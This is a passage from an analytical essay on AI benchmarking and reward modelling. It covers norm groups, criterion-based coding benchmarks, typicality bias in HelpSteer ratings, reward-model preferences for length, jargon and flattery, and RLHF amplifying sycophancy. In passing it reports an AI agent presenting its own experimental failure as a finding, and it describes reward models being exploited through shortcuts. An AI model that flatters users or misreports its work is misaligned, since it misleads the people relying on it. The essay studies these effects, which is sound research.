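More models are available now than when Burden wrote. Anthropic's internal version of one index uses about 300, according to a summary page titled *Epoch AI*. The models are still not a stable population, because many are successive versions from the same few companies.

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows how a score can change under these conditions. The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. New test results for Fable 5.1 may account for the difference, or new models may have altered the estimates of how hard each benchmark is. The difference matters because Lee also puts Fable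 5.1 exactly two points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because the underlying data overlap too little.

### Borrowing a human norm group

If AI systems don't form a stable population, an evaluator can compare them with people. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language models*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen tested four models that can read images on 88 questions from TIMSS 2011, an international test of eighth-grade mathematics. The norm groups were students from 56 countries and regions, each typically represented by a random sample of about 4,000 students from 150 schools.

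They scored the models by the percentage of correct answers, which is the usual method for AI benchmarks, and by item response theory, which estimates a proficiency θ from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of a correct answer is c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a student with θ = 0 has a 63 percent chance and a student with θ = 1 has an 88 percent chance.

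OpenAI's GPT-4 with Vision came first by both methods, ahead of the average student in every country. Its lead over South Korea was statistically clear in the percentages, but the error ranges overlapped under item response theory. Other places changed between methods, with Hungary falling five places in the displayed ranking and two of the other models moving ahead of Russia. A norm-referenced result can therefore depend on the scoring method even when the norm group stays the same.

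TIMSS supplies the norm group that Burden found missing. The students of 2011 are a large, well-sampled population, and a model's standing among them won't change when a company releases another model. But a norm group also has to resemble the test taker closely enough for a score to mean the same thing for both. Burden's example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test that indicates reasoning well in people. By the 1990s, computer programs were outscoring most people on it, though such a program could fail at everything else.

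Fang and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether a test validated on people is valid for language models, since models may reach their answers by different processes. They still prefer it to a test that nobody has validated. A related problem is that the difficulty values come from schoolchildren, and a calculation that thirteen-year-olds find hard may be easy for a model that struggles to read a simple diagram. So PATCH is evidence of how well GPT-4 with Vision answered these 88 questions compared with students, but much weaker evidence that the model could do whatever else a student with the same score can do.

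Burden's objection is strongest when someone reads a rank as a measure of ability. It has less force when a company is choosing between two models, because the company only needs to know which one does its work better. A direct comparison on that work can settle the choice without a reference population.

### What a good ranking can leave out

A set of questions that ranks models well may be poor at identifying what each model can't do. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied shortened versions of eight multilingual benchmarks. It grouped the questions by the ability each one tests, then checked whether a short version preserved the models' ranking and identified the three groups on which each model did worst.

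A random tenth of the questions closely reproduced the full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.94, but identified only 41 percent of the weakest groups of questions. A small group may hardly affect a model's total, and a random sample may include few or none of its questions. The method that best preserved the rankings, at 0.96, still missed about one of each model's three weakest groups.

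Liu and colleagues designed an alternative that reserves at least one question for every group when the budget allows. It found 9 percentage points more of the weakest groups than the best competing method at the same length, and its ranking correlation was about 0.02 below the best. Popham and Husek warned in 1969 that a ranking test may discard a question that a test of mastery needs. The benchmark results suggest that keeping such questions makes the ranking only slightly less accurate.

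An overall score can hide differences in strengths, even when the test is long. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks. A software company that chose by overall rank would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

### Benchmarks tied to a standard of work

Some developers try to avoid these problems by asking whether the people who normally do the work would accept what a model produces. Software is a clear example because open-source projects have maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code.

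An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, used a different fixed standard, under which a model passed a task if its change to fix a reported problem made the program pass a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 30 percent of the changes from a model that scored 60 percent on the benchmark.

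Both standards are criterion-referenced, so the gap depends on which criterion the benchmark uses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adds that a human developer could have revised a rejected change after feedback, while the agents got only one attempt. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure applies to older systems.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition whose standard is whether a maintainer would merge a code change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, in which an agent gets a copy of a project and one reported problem, and works without help. Graders run tests that the agent hasn't seen and apply a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, is cleanly written and follows the project's conventions. Cognition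 launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 with the same standard.

The requirement to follow conventions directly rewards code for resembling the existing codebase. A change that works but is written in an unfamiliar style can lose marks, regardless of what other models produce. This is usually reasonable in a shared codebase, because other people have to read and maintain the code. A similar requirement for short stories would push writers to imitate the stories already in the collection.

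Relative judgements can also enter through the choice of tasks. FrontierCode 1.1 reports results on a subset, its 100 hardest tasks. A model would probably score higher on an ordinary week's worth of repairs than on this subset. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) complain more generally in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers often calibrate benchmarks to what earlier AI could do, without reference to human performance.

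Their own test uses tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade each result against a rubric of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Mantell and Stewart report that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

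A score of 65 percent doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to doing the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Work with such a mistake can meet many of a rubric's requirements and still be unusable.

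The contrast with rankings was sharper in the next round, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that led Epoch's index with roughly equal scores. Against the work standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data center.

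The 17 points don't prove that fixed standards detect differences that comparisons miss. The index and the work test contain different tasks, and graders who only ranked the models' work on Epoch's tasks might well have put Fable 5.2 first too. But a ranking couldn't have shown that the first-placed model's work still needed correction before it could be used.

The failure on every task also needs careful interpretation, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation. They removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but a full account of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would include it as a pass.

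### A safe writer and a bold writer

Scores that record only wins or passes can also affect how much risk a model takes. Suppose that two models write stories, which a judge marks out of 10. The safe writer always gets 6. The bold writer gets 10 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Each competes against an opponent whose stories always get the same mark:

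| | Average mark | Wins against an opponent at 5 | Wins against an opponent at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe writer | 6.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Bold writer | 6.4 | 40% | 40% |

If the typical response scores 5, a developer who trains for wins will favour the safe writer, even though its stories are worse on average, because a 10 and a 6 both count as a win. If the opponent is strong enough that the safe writer never wins, the same training favours the bold writer.

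A fixed pass mark gives the same results as an opponent. At a pass mark of 5, the safe writer always passes and the bold writer passes 40 percent of the time. At 7, the safe writer never passes and the bold writer still passes 40 percent of the time. Which writer does better therefore depends on the score required, whether an opponent or a standard sets it. A developer who wants to encourage the bold writer can raise the required score or reward the average mark, which favours the bold writer whatever the required score is.

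A judge who records the size of each win falls somewhere in between. Beam's judge had five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which Reflection converted to rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a story three or more marks ahead of its opponent earns 1, one slightly ahead earns 0.75, one slightly behind earns 0.25, and one three or more marks behind earns 0. Against the opponent at 5, the safe writer now averages 0.75 and the bold writer 0.55, so the safe writer's lead shrinks from 0.60 to 0.20.

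Whether the bar is a fixed pass mark or an opponent does matter over time. A pass mark of 5 stays at 5 until someone changes it. But if the opponent is that year's typical model, and typical stories improve from 5 to 7, the reward will switch from the safe writer to the bold one even though no one decided it should.

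## The HelpSteer test of whether human raters prefer typical text

The Bradley–Terry formula, which ranks essays and chatbots, also turns people's choices between responses into the rewards that train a language model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If a reward model gives the glacier metaphor 1.2 and the river metaphor 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that 69 percent of raters will choose the glacier metaphor.

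### Rewards have no fixed zero

As with leaderboard ratings, only the difference between rewards matters. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) makes this point about Bradley–Terry scores in general. Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the prediction is still 69 percent. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predictions for those comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons.

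A reward can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not that either is good enough. Two answers about a drug dose could score 6.2 and 5.4 even if both would harm the patient, as long as raters thought one was less bad. A pass mark of 5 wouldn't help, because a score of 5 doesn't correspond to any fixed level of quality.

None of this favours typical text, because the formula doesn't measure how common a response is. If most raters choose the glacier, it gets the higher reward, however unusual it is.

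But if raters like familiar text for its own sake, the rewards will include that preference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a steady preference for familiar formats can fit Bradley–Terry rewards perfectly. Suppose the glacier is better than the river by 1.0, but familiarity adds 0.7 to the river's score. The glacier then leads by 0.3 and wins 57 percent of the votes. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether the glacier is slightly better, or much better but less familiar, and Xing proves that collecting more votes of the same kind can't settle the question.

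Familiarity also matters more when raters pay less attention. If hurried raters notice only half of the glacier's advantage, that advantage is worth 0.5 to them, and the river, with the same 0.7 bonus, wins 55 percent of the votes.

Uneven attention can distort a ranking even when raters don't prefer familiar text. In an example from Xing, response A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. A's strengths are subtle, so raters prefer it to B only 52.5 percent of the time, and to C equally often. C's faults are obvious next to B, so raters prefer B to C 62 percent of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings put B above A because of B's large win over C, even though a majority chose the better response in every pair. Xing also found inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes that exceeded chance and that no single set of ratings could reproduce. Uneven attention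 could cause them, but so could differences in what voters want.

### Measuring typicality bias

A researcher who wants to detect typicality bias needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the choices themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used separate ratings of correctness for this. They expected to find a bias because psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They describe the reward as a sum:

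r = r_true + α log π_ref

In this formula, r_true is how well the response does its task, π_ref is the probability that a base model gives the response, and α is the weight of typicality. The full version has another term that depends only on the prompt, which makes no difference because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. If α is zero, a response gets no extra reward for being more probable under the base model.

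The ratings come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built at NVIDIA. One language model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 people in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

*Verbalized Sampling* treats correctness as the true quality and helpfulness as the reward. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair had the same prompt and correctness score. They measured each response's typicality under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and checked whether the difference in typicality predicted which response had the higher helpfulness score.

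Raters did prefer more typical text, with an α of 0.57 under Llama and 0.65 under GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than its partner had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59 percent chance instead of 50. These figures imply that one standard deviation is about 0.6 in log-probability per token, which makes the average token in the more typical response about 1.8 times as probable. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

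HelpSteer's raters scored each response alone, using written definitions of every attribute and level, and Zhang and colleagues paired the responses afterwards. Comparing responses therefore can't have caused the link between typicality and helpfulness. If the link is a bias, developers can't remove it just by having raters score responses against guidelines like these instead of comparing them. However, the guidelines left room for taste, since they defined helpfulness only as how useful and helpful the response was overall.

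### How training would amplify the bias

In reinforcement learning, the reward pulls the model toward high-scoring responses and the KL penalty, with weight β, holds it near the reference model. *Verbalized Sampling* starts from a known result, which it takes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The model with the best balance between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

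π_ref × e^(r/β)

Replacing r with r_true + α log π_ref splits the exponential into e^(r_true/β) and e^((α/β) log π_ref). The latter equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in the formula gives

π_ref^γ × e^(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose that a base model answers the time prompt with a river half the time, a pickpocket 30 percent of the time and a glacier 20 percent of the time, and that all three metaphors are equally good. The factor e^(r_true/β) is then the same for all of them and cancels out. If α equals β, γ is 2, so training squares the base probabilities. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the new probabilities:

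| | No bias (γ = 1) | α = β (γ = 2) | α = 4β (γ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Pickpocket | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Glacier | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Without the bias, training leaves equally good responses as common as they were in the base model, but a modest preference for typical text can nearly eliminate the glacier, especially if β is small. A model can also lose variety without this bias. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training method itself tends to reduce variety.

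A large enough difference in quality can outweigh the bias. The glacier becomes more likely relative to the river if its r_true is higher by more than α × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92α. Typicality bias should therefore do the most damage when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, names and opening lines, and the least when one answer is clearly right.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

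The estimate of α depends on how well the correctness score captures quality. Two responses can contain the same facts while one is easier to follow. The clearer one may also be more predictable, and a rater who finds it more helpful isn't necessarily biased toward typical text.

HelpSteer includes a score for coherence, which covers consistency and clarity. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for correctness. Zhang and colleagues didn't match the pairs on coherence. This matters because they treat predictability under a base model as typicality, while Wang and colleagues themselves used it as an automatic measure of coherence.

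But the coherence scores probably don't explain the whole result. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for about 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises that to only 73.0 percent.

That leaves about 27 percent of the variance unexplained by the scores. Some of it may be typicality bias, and some may be real quality that the scores missed. The correctness scale has only five levels, so two responses that both score 3 may differ in how many mistakes they contain. The effect of typicality is also modest, so imperfect matching could account for much of it.

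Another problem is that Wang and colleagues deliberately included many tasks with a reference text, such as summarising a passage or extracting facts from it. A model given the passage can easily predict a summary that stays close to it. Raters may prefer such a summary because it is faithful rather than because its language is familiar. These tasks are also unlike the jokes and stories for which typicality bias would matter most.

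An improbable response is also not necessarily original. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of whether model judges share this preference for predictable text, warns that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and cites evidence that quality falls at both ends of the probability range. All of HelpSteer's responses came from one 43-billion-parameter model, and the least predictable ones may contain more errors than original ideas.

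*Verbalized Sampling* offers further evidence from 2,500 pairs in each of four other preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 52 to 62 percent of the time. This shows that preferred text tends to be more predictable, but it is weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer result because the researchers didn't control for quality. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

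It would be useful to repeat the test on the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024). Its correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so correctness accounts for about 89 percent of the variance in helpfulness and leaves much less for bias to explain. The higher correlation could mean that raters judged more carefully, or that they tended to give a response the same score on both measures. A stronger test would use creative prompts and pairs of responses that independent readers consider equally good.

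### Why the estimate doesn't fit the formula

Even if 0.57 measures bias alone, it can't simply replace α in γ = 1 + α/β. Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the sum over all tokens in the response.

HelpSteer's responses average 497 characters, or about 124 tokens at four characters per token. At that length, raising the per-token average by 0.1 raises the sum by 12.4. An α of 0.57 per unit of the per-token average is therefore 0.57/124, or about 0.0046, per unit of the sum.

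The difference is huge at the penalty weights that Wang and colleagues used for two of their comparison models, 0.005 for reinforcement learning and 0.2 for DPO:

| Value of γ | β = 0.005 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting 0.57 directly | 115 | 3.85 |
| Converting it for 124 tokens | 1.9 | 1.02 |
| Converting it for 20 tokens | 6.7 | 1.14 |

A model would give the river almost every time at a γ of 115, while the change at 1.02 would be too small to notice. The last row suggests the bias could matter more for a one-line joke or metaphor than for a long answer, but it assumes the same per-token preference holds for short responses, which the HelpSteer test didn't establish.

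These values are also rough because the formula describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop earlier. The formula also assumes that the reference model for the KL penalty is the base model used to measure typicality, but the reference is more often the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the two models differ, training still favours typical text, but it no longer raises one set of probabilities to a single power.

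Results in *HelpSteer* allow a loose check. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a base model. A perplexity of 8 means the base model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Their fine-tuned model's responses had a perplexity of 8.2. The figure was 3.4 after reinforcement learning at a β of 0.005 and 8.1 after DPO on the same preference data at a β of 0.2. This pattern fits the converted values, and the two trained models wrote responses of similar length. But the comparison is between single runs of different methods, and the text may have become more predictable because it had improved.

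Wang and colleagues trained the model with the lowest perplexity, 2.9, on individual scores, including HelpSteer's, instead of comparisons. They used a method called SteerLM, in which a model learns to write responses that match requested scores. Training on scores against written guidelines didn't prevent its text from being predictable. This may be partly because they requested the top score for helpfulness and correctness but zero for creativity and humour. The SteerLM model's responses were also about twice as long as the fine-tuned model's, and later words in a long text are often easier to predict.

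### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. In their illustration, five separate requests all produced the joke in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged", while one request for five jokes produced five different ones.

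They tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses per prompt. The diversity score is 100 percent minus the average similarity between sentence embeddings:

| Diversity score | One response per request | Five responses per request | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

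Verbalized sampling increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over single requests, but asking for five responses without probabilities achieved 59 to 89 percent of that gain. When human raters judged poems, the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems scored 1.90 with single requests, 2.07 with plain lists and 2.39 with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement, with scores of 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

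A later comparison found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every answer they could think of, with or without probabilities. For open-ended questions, they divided the total quality score of the distinct answers by the highest possible score for 200 answers, so 50 perfect answers would score 25 percent. With 50 answers, Llama 8B scored 10.0 percent without probabilities and 9.2 percent with them, and GPT-4o scored 11.0 and 8.7 percent. With instructions closer to the original method, the probabilities made almost no difference to either model's score. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, Llama scored 89.8 percent with probabilities and 88.6 percent without.

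The two studies used different measures and lists of different lengths, so the probabilities may still help with short lists of poems. But most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers at once. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them, which would increase variety regardless of what had reduced it. The remedy's success is therefore only weak evidence that typicality bias was the cause, though it does show that the model can still produce varied answers after training.

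Prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that putting some of the base model's layers back into an assistant increased diversity even when the researchers were already using verbalized sampling.

Liu and colleagues found that answers also became worse and more uneven as a list went on, and that single requests produced better answers on average. A user who wants one good metaphor about time may do better to ask for only one, even if it will probably be the usual comparison to a river.

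## Features that reward models push beyond normal human writing

Reward models favour features that ordinary writers use sparingly, such as bulleted lists and technical terms. Training on those rewards can make an assistant write less like most people, even though a typicality bias would pull it toward predictable text.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five such features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, flattery (excessive agreement with the user, also called sycophancy) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Its example of jargon takes the plain statement that exercise helps keep blood pressure and body weight healthy and rewrites it using terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

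Comparing ordinary long and short answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers often contain more information. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Rewriting changes other things too, so they compared the two rewritten versions with each other and left out the original. The method works less cleanly for vagueness, since a specific answer has to contain details that a vague one lacks.

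Each feature had 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, scored both answers in each pair. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which needed technical questions, the three voters were researchers on the study.

### How often reward models and people disagreed

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They also chose the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time.

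The reward models chose lists 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 percent of pairs. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but the two disagreed on 40.6 percent of pairs because they preferred flattery in different pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting by coin toss would average 0.75, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The raters averaged 0.72 on length and 0.74 on flattery, though the option to vote for a tie lowers these figures. Even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with many of these verdicts. The overall rates are more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out over 100 pairs. These errors also push rates toward 50 percent, so people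 may dislike padding even more than the 33.7 percent suggests.

### Tracing the preferences to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model can learn to use such a feature as a shortcut. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain that a shortcut predicts people's choices in the training data but misleads the reward model wherever that correlation no longer holds.

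On the rewritten pairs, the reward model relied on features that people mildly avoided. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people.

The training data don't fully explain the reward models' preferences. For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the Skywork data as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually rejected the longer answer, so a simple bias toward longer answers in the training choices can't account for the models' preference for length.

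*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives more direct evidence that training data can cause such preferences. The researchers removed format bias from preference data, then added biased examples. Even when these made up less than 1 percent of the data, the reward model developed a substantial format bias, which assistants then exploited during training.

### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples mixed in for lists and jargon. The changes, in percentage points, were:

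| Feature | How often models chose the answer with more of it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, almost entirely because of drops for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the intervals include zero, so the changes may be noise. If the increase for structure is real, a simple explanation is that the new examples always put the list in the losing answer, which teaches a reward model to avoid lists even where people like them.

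The retrained models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But the researchers tested them only on existing answers and didn't use them to train an assistant.

### Corrections that go too far or move the problem

Some newer reward models overcorrect for the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one from 2023 on school mathematics problems. The older model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. Padding the correct answers from about 170 words to nearly 480 raised this to 83.7 percent. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, did worse with padding, and one fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent.

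Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24 to 63 percent of the time, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations reduced the biases about length and hedging. This didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

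Correcting a reward for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token it wrote. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. This is probably because hedges add tokens, and reward models already give higher scores to answers without them.

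This was one small model, but few developers would have noticed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the measurements needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. Reward-model benchmarks can't show this either, because they use a fixed set of responses, while the harm appears in the new responses that an assistant learns to write.

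### Favouring the phrasing of other models

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the phrasing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how predictable a response was to that model, then subtracted the median for the other nine. The subtraction adjusts for how predictable the text is to language models in general, so a high result means the text sounds like that model in particular. They compared the results with the rewards for 4,800 responses to real users' prompts.

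The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1. But all five reward models gave higher rewards to phrasing typical of the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For the reward model with the highest correlation, this suggests that the phrasing accounts for about 14 percent (0.37²) of the variation in how it ranked responses.

The researchers didn't hold quality constant, so Qwen-like responses may simply have been better. But quality alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because phrasing characteristic of Gemma-3-12b, a larger and newer model, had almost no correlation with reward.

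The reward models also don't seem to favour the phrasing of the models they were built on. One built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's phrasing, while one built on Llama had a correlation of 0.08 with the same phrasing. Both came from the same training pipeline, so the preference data they share is a more likely source of their preferences than their base models.

Like HelpSteer, those data consist largely of responses written by language models. The reward's norm group is therefore earlier models, and people only choose among the responses those models wrote. A response can be typical of this group but unlike anything most people would write.

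### How a small preference grows

As in the earlier analysis of typicality bias, training moves a response's probability toward π_ref × e^(r/β). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the reference model's responses. When optimization is weak, this means responses with the feature get higher rewards on average. When it is strong, a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether the feature becomes more or less common.

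They tested this with flattery. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 percent of prompts, reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. They then had an assistant write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, flattery became more common on the prompts where reward models had favored agreement and less common on the rest.

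Training can also increase a feature beyond the amounts raters saw. Suppose the number of technical terms per hundred words is normally distributed across responses, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so raters almost never see more than 5. Suppose also that each extra term raises the reward by 0.18, which means raters choose the response with one more term 54.5 percent of the time. After training, the average is 2 + 0.18/β, which is 2.9 terms at a β of 0.2, 5.6 at 0.05 and 11 at 0.02.

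Raters might hate a response with 11 terms per hundred words, but the reward model has no comparisons to learn that from. A real reward model's scores needn't rise in a straight line with the number of terms, and developers can collect new comparisons as the responses change. Without new comparisons, the model can only extrapolate the reward for an eleventh term from the first few.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward for this personality tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

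During training, mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many of them in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, so the pattern had carried over into that model's training examples. This kind of drift isn't limited to preference scoring, since the reward was meant to encourage a personality rather than to predict which response people prefer.

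### A shifted average and reduced variety

An assistant's average style can move without its responses becoming more alike. In the example of technical terms, training raises the average but leaves the standard deviation at 1, because the reward favours more terms by the same amount at every level. A reward for closeness to some target has a different effect. The table uses a β of 0.05, and the last two rows subtract 0.075 times the squared distance from the target:

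| What the reward favours | Average number of terms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 2 | 1 |
| More terms | 5.6 | 1 |
| Closeness to the old average of 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Closeness to 6 | 5 | 0.5 |

Only the third row describes a pull toward the typical response. In the last row, responses become more alike while moving away from what used to be typical.

A feature that is either present or absent can produce the same combination without any target. Suppose a reference model uses lists in 10 percent of its responses, and a reward model attributes the whole 65.5 percent preference in the Skywork data to the list itself. That preference corresponds to odds of 1.9 to 1, and training multiplies the reference model's odds of using a list by 1.9 raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 0.2, lists appear in 73 percent of responses. At 0.1, they appear in 98.5 percent, so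 nearly all responses share a format that used to be rare.

An assistant's responses can have a narrow range of ideas and still be written in an unusual style. An assistant asked for a metaphor about time might praise the question, offer a river and explain it in three bullet points. The river is a familiar choice, but few people would present it that way. If the assistant does this every time, a diversity score computed from its own responses will show that they are alike, but a comparison with human answers is needed to measure how far their shared style has moved from human writing.

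## Infinity-Chat and the loss of minority preferences

Assistants from different companies often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity in more than 70 language models. They also collected 31,250 human judgments to test how well reward models and model judges score responses when people disagree about them or like two about equally.

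### How alike the answers were

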